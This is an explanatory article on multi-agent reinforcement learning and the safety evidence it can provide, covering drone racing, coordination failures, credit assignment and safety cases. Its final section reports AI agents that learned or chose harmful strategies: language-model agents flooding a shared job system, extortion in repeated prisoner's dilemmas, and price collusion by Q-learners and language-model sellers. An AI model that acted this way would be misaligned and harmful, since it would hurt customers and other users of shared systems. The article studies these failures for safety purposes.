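# Multi-agent training scenarios as safety evidence for reinforcement learning systems

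## Learned controllers, shared environments and safety evidence

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program, called an agent, acts in an environment, usually a simulated one, and receives a numerical score after each action. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to raise its scores. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, two or more agents act in the same environment and at least one of them is learning. Engineers use it to train systems that must work among others, such as cars at a junction, drones in shared airspace or software agents on one computer system.

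A shared simulation can also serve as a test. If a controller has flown thousands of races without hitting another drone, that can be evidence that it is safe around other drones. The strength of that evidence depends on what kind of drones the others were, how many there were, and whether any were designed to cause a crash.

### A drone that must pass gates without hitting others

In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained quadrotors to race around a 75-metre indoor circuit with seven gates. The drones weigh 220 grams each and fly three laps, up to four at a time, reaching 22 metres per second. Each drone has to pass the gates in order, quickly, without hitting a gate, a wall or another drone.

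The learned controller is a *policy*, a function from observations to actions. Here it is a neural network, with no hand-written rules for overtaking or giving way. Fifty times a second, it receives the drone's own position, velocity and orientation, the location of the next two gates, and the relative position and velocity of every other drone. Cameras around the arena supply all of this information. The network outputs the total thrust and the rate of turn about each of three axes.

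The *reward* is the score for a single time step. A drone earns about one point for each metre it gains on the next gate, plus up to a hundredth of a point per step for its place in the race. It loses a little for spinning. It also loses points when another drone comes within 20 centimetres, and the penalty rises steeply as the gap closes. A collision normally ends the run and subtracts at least one more point, though the simulator continues the flight after a tenth of drone-to-drone collisions because real drones sometimes survive them.

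What the algorithm tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the run, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17 (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). Training repeats a cycle in which the algorithm flies the current policy, records what happened, and adjusts the network so that actions with a better return than expected become more likely. For the racing policy, this took 200 million simulated steps, about 27 hours on one graphics card.

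The reward function penalises crashes but does not rule them out. Judging by the published coefficients, the final penalty for hitting another drone at full speed is a little over one point, roughly the reward for a metre of progress. The drone is also deterred by the proximity penalty just before contact and the loss of all the reward it would have received afterwards. When Geles and colleagues lowered the weight on proximity to other drones, the policies flew faster and crashed more. At the weight they chose, when four copies of the policy race each other, each drone completes on average a little over 89% of the 21 gate passages before it crashes or finishes. A high return is therefore not a measure of safety, and evaluators need to count crashes directly.

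### Markov games

The standard model of several agents in one environment is the *Markov game*. It has a set of states $S$ and, for each agent $i$, a set of actions $A_i$ and a reward function $R_i$. It also has a transition rule $T(s' \mid s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which gives the probability of each next state $s'$ from the current state and the *joint action*, meaning the actions of all $N$ agents together. In the drone race the state covers where every drone is and how it is moving. Agent $i$'s objective is its expected discounted return:

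$$J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t^{\,i}\right]$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the agent's own policy and $\pi_{-i}$ denotes the other agents' policies. The expectation is taken over the races that all these policies produce together, so a policy's score depends on which policies it races against.

Murphy writes out what this looks like from one agent's position. Let $\pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ be the probability that the other agents, each following its own policy, take the combination of actions $a_{-i}$ in state $s$. Agent $i$ in effect faces the transition rule

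$$T_i(s' \mid s, a_i) = \sum_{a_{-i}} \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid s)\; T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i})$$

For each agent, the rule that determines how its environment changes includes the other agents' policies. Replacing one partner with another therefore changes the agent's environment, even if the gates, walls and air stay the same.

Markov games differ in how the agents' interests relate. With *identical* interests, all agents receive the same reward, as in a team task. With *opposed* interests, the rewards sum to zero, as in chess, so one side gains only what the other loses. All other games are *mixed*. Most traffic is mixed because each driver wants to arrive first but none wants a collision. The drone race is also mixed, although only one drone can win. The drones compete for a fixed total of position points, but a collision penalizes both drones involved.

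A set of policies, one per agent, is a *Nash equilibrium* if no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. A game may have several such equilibria with very different returns.

Strategies can be in equilibrium and still lead to crashes. Murphy works through the game of Chicken, in which two cars drive at each other. If both drivers hold course, they get 0 each, and if both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one holds course, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. In two of the equilibria, one driver always holds course and the other always swerves. In a third, each driver holds course at random one time in three. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, yet they crash in one meeting out of nine.

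### Three ways of training together

In *self-play*, an agent trains against current, and sometimes also past, copies of itself. In *independent learning*, each agent updates its own policy and treats the others as part of the environment. In *centralised training*, the learning algorithm can use information from all the agents, such as their observations and actions, but each finished policy acts only on its own agent's observations.

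*An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) describes centralized training for decentralized execution as the most common arrangement in the field, between full central control and agents that never share anything. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) also ranks it as the most common in transport, but notes that it needs central infrastructure during training, which privacy or limited observability can rule out. The racing policy came from league training, a method related to self-play in which the agent also trains against a stored pool of policies trained in other ways.

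### Safety cases

In *Learning Safe Control for Multi-Robot Systems*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2023) take their definition of safety from formal logic: "something bad never happens". In practice, this means that the system starts inside a set of safe states and stays there. The paper separates conditions that an engineer can check for one robot, such as keeping clear of a wall, from conditions that involve the whole group, such as keeping the distance $\|p_i - p_j\|$ between every pair of robots $i$ and $j$ above some limit. A claim that a controller avoids collisions with others is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which others.

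In safety engineering, a *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965 and quotes a definition that ties each case to "a given application in a given operating environment". *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three usual parts of a safety case. The *claim* is a statement that is true or false, the *evidence* is material such as test results, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

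For the drones, a claim might be that the chance of a collision in a race is below some limit in this arena, with up to three other drones of specified types. The evidence would be a log of races. The claim would also need an argument that future races will resemble the logged ones, and making that argument is most of the difficulty when there are several agents.

Feakins and colleagues object that safety cases for advanced AI tend to rest on developers having looked for problems before release and found none. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers do not build to a full specification of behaviour and discover much of what a system does only after training it. Both points apply to a learned controller. The choice of training partners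 is one of its main engineering decisions and belongs in the safety case, but nobody can infer the resulting behaviour from that choice, so the safety case has to rely on tests more than it would for a turbine.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

Multi-agent scenarios might support four different claims about a controller: that it works with the partners it trained with, with unfamiliar partners, among more agents than it trained with, or against an agent that tries to make it fail. The chance that controller $\pi$ fails with partners $q$ in a group of $n$ agents is $F(\pi, q, n)$. Good results with the training partners show that $F$ is small for a few values of $q$ at one value of $n$. A claim about unfamiliar partners concerns the average of $F$ over a wider population of partners. A claim about larger groups concerns $F$ at larger $n$, and a claim about attack concerns the maximum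 of $F$ over every opponent the controller might meet. A small average does not rule out a large maximum, and a good result at one group size does not show that $F$ is small at others.

Geles and colleagues trained four drones together using independent learning. The drones avoided each other almost perfectly, each following a racing line that fitted around the others. When the researchers raced each policy against copies of itself, which it had not encountered in training, average race completion fell to about 60%. The drones flew as well as before on the same track, but they had learned to fit around three particular neighbours.

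The league-trained policy did better against an unfamiliar opponent. It raced Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss drone racing champion who had played no part in its training. The drone finished all five of its duels with Schaepper, and in four races of three drones against him, the drones completed 91.67% of the distance on average. These results are evidence of how the policy performs with an unfamiliar partner, but they come from only one pilot and nine races. Schaepper completed only 53% of the duel distance on average, so the drone flew much of it without an opponent. One duel also included a mid-air contact, which the drone's 100% completion score does not reflect.

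The league policy trained in groups of four and does worse on a more crowded track. It completes about 90% of the race among four copies of itself, but 56% among eight. Some decline is expected, because four drones make six pairs that can collide and eight make 28. Geles and colleagues present the result as generalisation beyond the training conditions, which is fair as a comparison, since the policy held up better than one trained by self-play alone. However, a 56% completion rate is evidence against a claim that eight such drones can safely share the track.

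None of these races included an opponent trained to make the controller crash. Schaepper was trying to win, not searching for an approach angle that the policy handles badly, and ordinary races may never include one. There is reason to expect such weak spots. Murphy notes that self-play settles on an equilibrium in zero-sum games where both sides see everything, but in other games it can cycle and leave policies that an opponent can easily exploit.

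### Training scenarios and test scenarios

Developers use a scenario for training when its rewards change the controller's policy, and for testing when they fix the policy and count failures. They can use the same simulator for both, but using the same partners weakens the test, because training has already pushed the policy towards whatever works with them. A good score could then come from a general ability to avoid other drones or from familiarity with these particular ones, and developers could not tell which from the test. The four drones that learned side by side would have passed such a test almost perfectly. The same problem arises when developers pick the best of several trained policies by racing them against the test partners, because those partners have then influenced which policy is chosen.

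The remedy is to test the controller with a *held-out partner*, one it never met in training, but partners can be held out to different degrees. Geles and colleagues' largest simulated evaluation consisted of 64,000 four-drone races, with contestants drawn from a pool of policies made by five training methods. Two of these methods, solo training for pure speed and independent learning, had also supplied opponents for the league. The individual policies may well have been new to the league-trained drone, but it had already practised against drones that flew in the same style and ignored their opponents. Most of its rivals had not, so some of its lead may reflect better preparation for these opponents.

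One way to keep the two uses apart is to assign them to different people. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes AMLAS-RL, an assurance method in which an independent team writes a verification plan that the developers do not see. The paper's example is a single simulated vehicle that must reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in no more than 10% of missions. In 500 trials with random starting positions, much like those in training, the vehicle met all three requirements, reaching the goal 60.8% of the time and averaging 15.5 steps in unsafe zones. The verification team also ran 250 trials that began close to the obstacle. In these, the vehicle failed two of the three requirements, reaching the goal in 57.6% of missions and averaging 23.5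 steps in unsafe zones.

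## Why agents that learn together can fail with anyone else

Two agents can have exactly the same reward function and still fail to work together to earn the reward. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) calls this *miscoordination* and distinguishes it from conflict between agents with different goals and from unwanted collusion. The learning process can produce miscoordination even when the reward function is well designed.

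Engineers usually track training by plotting average return against the amount of training. For one agent in a fixed environment, a curve that rises and levels off is a fair sign that the agent has learned its task. In joint training, agents can produce the same curve and still fail in several ways.

### The environment moves while the agent learns

The transition rule that one agent faces is an average of the true rule $T$, weighted by the other agents' policies, and during joint training those policies keep changing. Let $\pi_{-i}^{(k)}(a_{-i} \mid s)$ be the probability that, after $k$ rounds of updates, the others take the combination of actions $a_{-i}$. One more round of learning changes agent $i$'s rule $T_i^{(k)}$ by

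$$T_i^{(k+1)} - T_i^{(k)} = \sum_{a_{-i}} T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_{-i}) \left[ \pi_{-i}^{(k+1)}(a_{-i} \mid s) - \pi_{-i}^{(k)}(a_{-i} \mid s) \right]$$

The physics in $T$ stays fixed. The difference is zero only if the other agents have stopped changing or their changes have no effect on what happens next. Researchers call an environment that shifts like this *non-stationary*.

Suppose a car learns to drive straight into a junction because the other car gives way 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the other car learns to go first more often and now gives way only 40% of the time. Driving straight in now leads to a conflict 60% of the time, but the first car's estimate of that action's value is based on the other car's earlier behavior.

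Single-agent algorithms have been proven to converge on the right value estimates given enough experience, but the proofs assume that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the agent's own action. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), simultaneous learning breaks this assumption, and independent learners may never converge outside a few special settings. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites a proof that policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy to favour actions with better returns, fail to converge in some simple games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs.

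Training can still succeed without the guarantee. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) lists structured cases where proofs do exist, including two-player zero-sum games. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* (2026) reports that independent learning with PPO, a standard single-agent algorithm, is competitive with specialised multi-agent methods on some cooperative tasks after modest tuning.

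Treating the whole group as one agent would remove the problem, but that agent would have to choose among a very large number of joint actions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calculates that ten agents with five actions each have $5^{10}$, or 9,765,625, joint actions. When the resulting policy runs, it may also need information that no single agent has.

Independent learning tends to work when each agent can keep up with gradual changes in the others. In *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) found that old data makes this harder. They trained teams of three and five soldiers in the video game StarCraft, with each soldier learning separately. Their algorithm normally uses a replay memory, a store of past experience that it samples repeatedly, but in joint training the older entries record fights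 alongside teammates that have since changed. Without the memory, the agents performed even worse, and with one type of network their performance dropped sharply late in training. The best fix for that network was to give each agent two extra inputs, the training round and the current rate of random actions, so that it could tell earlier versions of its teammates from later ones.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy stays the same, because the other agents have updated theirs. This non-stationarity makes both falls and rises on a training curve ambiguous, since each point is measured with a different set of partners. If a car's success rate climbs from 60% to 80%, the car may have learned to drive, or the traffic may have learned to avoid it. Engineers can separate the two explanations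 by running saved versions of the car against one frozen set of partners.

### Two safe conventions and a crash between them

Two drivers approach each other on an unmarked road. Each can keep to its own left or its own right, and both receive the same reward:

| | Other keeps left | Other keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep left** | 1 | −1 (crash) |
| **Keep right** | −1 (crash) | 1 |

"Both left" and "both right" are equally safe equilibria. Each is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone follows it.

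If the other driver keeps left with probability $p$, keeping left earns $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$ on average and keeping right earns $1 - 2p$. Left is better whenever $p$ exceeds one half. Untrained drivers start near one half, a few chance meetings push them toward one side, and from then on each driver's learning reinforces the other's. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, ran 100 trials of a game with this structure. Independent learners coordinated quickly, reaching each of the two equilibria in about half the trials.

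When two drivers from separate training runs meet, there is a 50% chance that their runs settled on the same side of the road and they pass safely. Otherwise they crash every time they meet, although neither had crashed since early in training.

The training curves don't show this problem. Every run climbs to a reward of 1 and stays there, and the curves from ten runs overlap, which engineers normally read as a sign that the training is reproducible. Left and right earn the same reward, so a plot of reward can't distinguish the runs that chose left from those that chose right. Counting which side each run chose would distinguish them, but engineers would have to know to count that. In a real controller, the convention might involve timing, or how wide a gap signals that another agent may enter.

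Success at board games such as Go is little evidence that agents trained together will coordinate with strangers, because coordination games lack a guarantee that two-player zero-sum games provide. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018) explains that in a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same result, whatever the opponent does. Self-play that fully converges at Go therefore produces a player that no stranger can exploit.

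Their own experiment put ten learning agents on a grid of roads, each with a destination and a limited view. Across training runs, two incompatible conventions emerged, which differed in the side of the road the agents drove on. Agents scored well with their training partners and worse with agents from the other convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich then added a term to the training objective that rewarded agreement with a small sample of recorded behaviour from the group the agent was going to join:

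$$\lambda \sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi_i(a \mid s)$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the sample and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A few observations were enough to steer learning to the right side of the road, but imitating them without reinforcement learning was not enough. The method suits roads, where a convention already exists and someone can record it, but newly opened drone airspace may have no convention to sample.

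Hammond and colleagues tested what happens when language models follow conflicting conventions. They fine-tuned one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which cars pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. GPT-4 wrote the question-and-answer pairs used for training, and people reviewed them. In each simulation, an emergency vehicle approached from behind on a two-lane road. A vision model described the scene in words, and each driving model replied with an action, such as moving to the right lane. A run counted as a failure if conflicting moves blocked the emergency vehicle.

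The American and Indian models failed in 31 of 40 simulations, or 77.5%. Two unspecialised copies of GPT-3.5 failed in 2 of 40.

Forty runs is a small sample, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. If the runs were independent, the 95% intervals are roughly 62–88% and 1–17%. The result is harder to interpret, because the published comparison pairs the specialised models with unspecialised ones, not with a second model tuned on the same country's rules. Testing that pair would show how much of the failure came from clashing conventions and how much from fine-tuning making the models worse at driving in general. The researchers report that the models often conflicted over which side to take, which supports the first explanation. They also caution that the set-up may not reflect real cars with complex sensors and continuous control. The experiment covers only one rule, which the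 researchers taught by supervised fine-tuning. It therefore illustrates what happens when two conventions meet, but it is no evidence that reinforcement learning creates them, and the traffic grid is better evidence of that.

GPT-3.5 is also an old model. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), current coding agents wrote programs to play cooperative games, and programs by different agents remained compatible with each other. One test used Hanabi, a card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. The Fable model's program scored 14.87 when paired with a bot that follows a set of human conventions. After Fable received a description of those conventions, the score rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot achieves with copies of itself. Written conventions therefore help a great deal when there is time to exchange them, but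 there may not be time when, for example, an ambulance is coming up from behind.

Separately trained agents do not always clash. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), five independently trained sets of simulated drivers did about as well with drivers from the other sets as with their own partners. Perhaps drivers depend less on convention on a mapped city street than on an empty road.

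Training can also discourage agents from settling on arbitrary conventions by rewarding randomness. *High entropy leads to symmetry-equivariant policies in Dec-POMDPs* (2025) reports that with a large enough bonus for randomness, agents scored nearly as well with strangers as with their own training partners in Hanabi and in the cooking game Overcooked. According to the same paper, though, the resulting policies can do very poorly even with their training partners. In the two-driver game, for example, a policy that treats left and right alike can only pick at random, so two such drivers crash in half their meetings.

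### The climbing game, or settling for a forgiving action

Left and right are equally good, so the only danger is a mismatch. Learners can also agree on something and be wrong about it. Claus and Boutilier devised the *climbing game* to study this. Two agents each choose one of three actions, and both receive the number in the matching cell:

| | Partner plays a | Partner plays b | Partner plays c |
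|---|---|---|---|
| **Play a** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Play b** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Play c** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best outcome is obvious from the table: both play a and receive 11. Independent learners do not see the table. They see only their own action and the reward that followed, and early in training their partner is acting more or less at random. Against a random partner, the agent choosing the row earns on average:

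- a: $(11 - 30 + 0)/3 = -6.3$
- b: $(-30 + 7 + 6)/3 = -5.7$
- c: $(0 + 0 + 5)/3 = 1.7$

Action c looks best by a wide margin because it is the only one that never gives a negative payoff. It also looks best to the agent choosing the column, whose averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7. Both agents start to play c and gradually settle on the outcome worth 5.

In Claus and Boutilier's runs, the agents then moved to b. Once the column agent was reliably playing c, the row agent found that b earned 6, and the column agent then found that b against b earned 7. They stay there because neither agent can gain by changing its action alone. An agent that switches to a while its partner still plays b earns −30 instead of 7. If the partner plays a with probability $p$ and b otherwise, action a earns the row agent $41p - 30$, while c earns 0. Action a is therefore worth trying only once the partner already plays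 it about 73% of the time, and the partner faces much the same obstacle.

Researchers call this *relative overgeneralisation*. Agents judge an action by its average result given a partner's current behaviour, so they pass over actions that give high rewards only when the partner plays its part. Claus and Boutilier proved that independent learners in repeated cooperative games settle on an equilibrium if random exploration fades out in a suitable way, but the proof does not guarantee that the equilibrium is the best one. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012) tuned the exploration of ordinary Q-learning as well as they could, and it found the best joint action in 16% of 500 trials of the climbing game.

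Shi and Liu (2022), in *CURO*, found the same problem in newer algorithms, both those that estimate the value of actions and those that adjust the policy directly. In centralised training, a central critic (the network that estimates returns) can learn that both agents choosing a is worth 11, but *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that each agent's update still averages over what its partner currently does. The expected update is therefore the same as an independent learner's.

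Optimistic learners, which assume that bad results were the partner's fault and remember mainly the good ones, do better. Matignon and colleagues tested a strict version that ignores every result worse than the best so far, and it found the payoff of 11 in every trial. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) reports a similar success with a modern deep-learning algorithm. But when Matignon and colleagues ran a variant in which the payoff for b with b varied at random around 7, the strict version succeeded in only 7% of trials because it mistook lucky draws for the true value. Optimism is also a safety concern, because a learner that dismisses every penalty as a partner's mistake will also dismiss penalties that come from a real hazard.

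In the climbing game, the training curve rises from below zero to 5, then 6, then 7, and goes flat, which looks like textbook convergence. The curve doesn't show that a payoff of 11 was available, and in a real task no one has the payoff table to check against.

Missing the 11 lowers performance but need not be a safety problem. Two cars that both creep through a junction lose time but don't crash. The −30 matters more for safety. An agent from one of the successful runs plays a, an agent from one of the other runs plays b, and together they get the worst result in the game. An algorithm that finds the best outcome only some of the time therefore produces agents that are dangerous to each other. Action c, which good training abandons, is the only one that is safe with every partner.

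### Cycling and forgetting

The learners so far have settled on a strategy, but in rock-paper-scissors they may never settle. Suppose an agent trains against the latest copy of itself until it finds the best reply. Version 1 plays rock, so version 2 learns paper, version 3 learns scissors, and version 4 learns rock again. Each new version always beats the one before it, but version 3 loses to version 1, and version 4 is identical to version 1.

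Smaller steps do not help. The equilibrium is to play each move one third of the time. Let $u$ and $v$ be the two players' departures from that mixture, and let $A$ be the table of payoffs, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If both players follow their own gradient at the same moment with step size $\eta$, then

$$u \leftarrow u + \eta A v, \qquad v \leftarrow v + \eta A u$$

Working this through gives

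$$\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 \;\leftarrow\; (1 + 3\eta^2)\left(\|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2\right)$$

Each step is tangent to a circle around the equilibrium, so the players spiral outward. With $\eta = 0.1$, their squared distance from the equilibrium doubles about every 23 steps until some move's probability reaches zero.

Known methods can stop this. In *fictitious play*, each player responds to the average of its opponent's past play, which damps the cycle. *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms to Foundation Models* describes another method, in which one player learns much more slowly than the other, and cites a proof that under mild conditions the pair converges in two-player zero-sum games. League training, which uses a stored pool of opponents, builds on an idea similar to fictitious play.

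Agents can cycle when they share a goal as well as in contests like rock-paper-scissors. If one of the two drivers keeps left and the other keeps right, they crash. Each then switches to the best reply to what the other just did, so they crash again and both switch back. People who meet in a corridor can block each other in the same way, but they get past because somebody hesitates. Learners that update simultaneously, with no randomness, have nothing to break the cycle.

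The usual self-play curves are nearly useless for spotting any of this. An agent wins half of all decided games against its current copy by symmetry, whether it is improving, going in circles or standing still. If it is going in circles, its record against the previous version still looks like steady progress, and only games against much older versions show the problem.

Forgetting is harder to see, and it can happen even when agents aren't competing. Later updates to a neural network can overwrite what it learned from earlier situations. If cars train together until they all give way properly, near-collisions become rare, so the cars stop practising emergency swerves and may lose the skill. The return does not fall, because the situation that would expose the lost skill no longer comes up in training. The return may even peak when the cars are least prepared for a driver who does not give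 way.

### Credit for a shared reward

When a whole team receives one reward, each agent has to determine how much of it resulted from its own actions. The traffic signals in *Decentralized Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Resilient Critical Infrastructures* (2026) are an example. The queue at one junction depends on the lights upstream and downstream, so a shorter queue doesn't establish whether that junction's own signal timing was responsible.

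The difficulty grows with the size of the team. If the team reward is the sum of independent contributions of equal variance from $n$ agents, each agent accounts for $1/n$ of the reward's variance. With ten agents, 90% of the variance comes from the others, and an agent needs roughly ten times as much experience to detect the effect of its own actions as it would alone.

Exploration adds to the noise. If each agent takes a random action with probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that at least one does is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^n$, which Matignon and colleagues call the global exploration. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it is 19% for two agents and 65% for ten. So at least one agent in a team of ten is acting randomly most of the time, and all ten learn from the result.

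One response is to ask what would have happened if only this agent had acted differently. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes how COMA, a method that trains with a central critic, does this. Agent $i$'s credit is the critic's estimate for what the team actually did, minus a baseline $b_i$:

$$\text{credit}_i = Q(s, \mathbf{a}) - b_i, \qquad b_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i)}\big[\,Q(s, x, \mathbf{a}_{-i})\,\big]$$

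$Q(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the critic's estimate of the team's return after the joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes. The baseline replaces agent $i$'s action with its average behaviour and keeps the other agents' actions fixed.

Say one drone passes a gate, which earns the team 1, while another hits a wall, which loses 5. The team's total is −4, so naive learning would make the first drone less likely to pass gates. Suppose the first drone passes the gate half the time and otherwise misses it and earns nothing. Its baseline is then $0.5 \times (-4) + 0.5 \times (-5) = -4.5$, and its credit is $-4 - (-4.5) = +0.5$. The −5 from the other drone's crash is in both the total and the baseline, so it cancels.

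This removes noise, but it does not solve the climbing game. Whenever the partner plays b, the formula still assigns a large negative credit to action a, which is correct because a was a bad choice with that partner. The method also depends on a critic that can accurately estimate the value of actions the agent did not take.

Poor credit assignment usually makes a team's learning curve rise slowly and unevenly, especially in larger teams. A smooth curve doesn't prove that credit assignment is good, because it plots only the team's total reward. One agent may be idle while the rest do the work. Worse, one drone in a team of four may fly straight ahead while the other three have learned to avoid it. The log shows no collisions for any of the four, though only three learned to prevent them. Two copies of the straight-flying drone would run into each other.

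Engineers can look for this by replacing one agent at a time with a simple fixed behaviour and measuring how the team's return and collision count change. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) argue for testing teams with members from a separate training process. They warn that a team can fail entirely when ordinary events, such as a software update or a broken part, change how some of its members behave.

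## Harmful behaviour that joint training can reward

Clashing conventions and poor credit assignment reduce agents' reward, so a better learning algorithm would tend to remove them. But an agent that grabs a shared resource, fixes a price or copies a teammate's cheat may earn more reward by doing so, and a better algorithm will find that behaviour sooner.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two companies fly delivery drones from one charging station. Each drone can take only the charge it needs, or it can hoard the charger. The first number in each cell is the reward of the drone choosing the row:

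| | Other shares | Other hoards |
|---|---|---|
| **Share** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Hoard** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each player gains by *defecting* (here, hoarding) whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if they had *cooperated*.

If the other drone shares with probability $p$, sharing earns $3p$ on average and hoarding earns $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$. Hoarding is ahead by $1 + p$, which is positive for every $p$, so learning pushes both drones toward it. When both share with the same probability $p$, each one's expected reward is

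$$3p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2$$

Drones that start by choosing actions at random ($p = 0.5$) earn 2.25 each at first and 1 each by the end of training. Each update to a drone raises its reward given what the other is doing at the time, so the loss comes from the other drone's updates.

In 2017, Leibo and colleagues extended the dilemma to simulated worlds, where cooperation is a property of an agent's whole policy rather than a single move. In their Gathering game, two independent learners collected apples, and each could fire a beam that temporarily removed the other from play. Firing earned no direct reward. The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce, but mostly left each other alone when apples were plentiful. The scenario's designer sets the supply of apples, so a seemingly incidental choice can determine whether training produces aggression.

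Language-model agents can run into the same problem without further training. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. The agents wrote programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

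### Cooperation through mutual extortion

If the same two players meet many times, each can respond to what the other did before, and cooperation can become an equilibrium. Independent learners still tend to end up in mutual defection. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) presents a training method that avoids this.

The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent was a sequence model, a network that takes in the whole history of the game so far, so it could change its play during a game without changing its weights. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly drawn players with fixed strategies. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents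 received no label showing which kind of partner they faced.

With this mixed pool, the agents learned to cooperate under both learning algorithms the researchers tried. They ended in mutual defection when the pool had no fixed players, and they also defected when the researchers kept the mixed pool but told each agent who its partner was.

Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages to explain this:

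1. They trained an agent against the fixed players alone. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during the game and switch to the best reply.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned *extortion*, which means playing so that the other side's best reply is to keep cooperating while the extorter takes the larger share.
3. They set two extorters against each other. Each pushed the other toward cooperation within a game, and the weight updates then made the change permanent.

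The labelled condition is the more informative comparison because, for one of the algorithms, removing the pool also removed some preliminary training on games between fixed players. Adding labels left the pool in place and still destroyed cooperation, presumably because an agent that knows its partner does not need to infer anything from the partner's play. A designer might add such a label to an agent's observations, believing it harmless.

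This result comes from training, with ten random seeds per condition, but the game had only two players and two actions. The cooperation also grew out of exploitation, because the agent in the second stage exploited a partner that adapted and could not retaliate. A test that pairs such agents only with equals could therefore miss how they treat a more accommodating partner.

### Learned price collusion

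Cooperation between agents is desirable only if their rewards reflect the interests of everyone affected. If the two drones were instead two sellers, sharing would correspond to keeping the price high, and hoarding to undercutting. The sellers' best joint outcome would be a cartel, because the customers who pay the higher price have no reward function in the game.

Suppose each seller keeps its price high until the other undercuts, and competes for ever afterwards. With discount factor $\gamma$, staying in the cartel is worth $3/(1-\gamma)$. Undercutting is worth 5 once and then 1 in every later period, or $5 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. Staying in is at least as good when

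$$3 \ge 5(1-\gamma) + \gamma, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Developers often train with discount factors near 0.99, far above this threshold. The calculation shows that a cartel can hold once it exists, but not whether agents will learn to form one.

Calvano and colleagues showed in 2020 that joint training can reward collusion. They let simple Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market over hundreds of thousands of periods. The programs could not communicate and had no instruction to collude, yet they settled on prices well above the competitive level, typically earning 70–90% of the extra profit that a monopoly would have made. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both prices then climbed back over several periods. This punishment and recovery is better evidence of collusion than high prices alone,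 which could have come from programs that had not finished learning to compete.

Collusion is harder to notice during training than failure in the prisoner's dilemma, where the training curve falls. Colluding agents earn more, so the curve rises and a developer who tracks profit will think the training has succeeded.

Anthropic ran a similar pricing game with between three and eight language-model agents, each told to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. The models' weights were fixed, so the experiment concerns deployment rather than training. It shows that current models can already collude, whereas Calvano's programs had to learn to do so from scratch.

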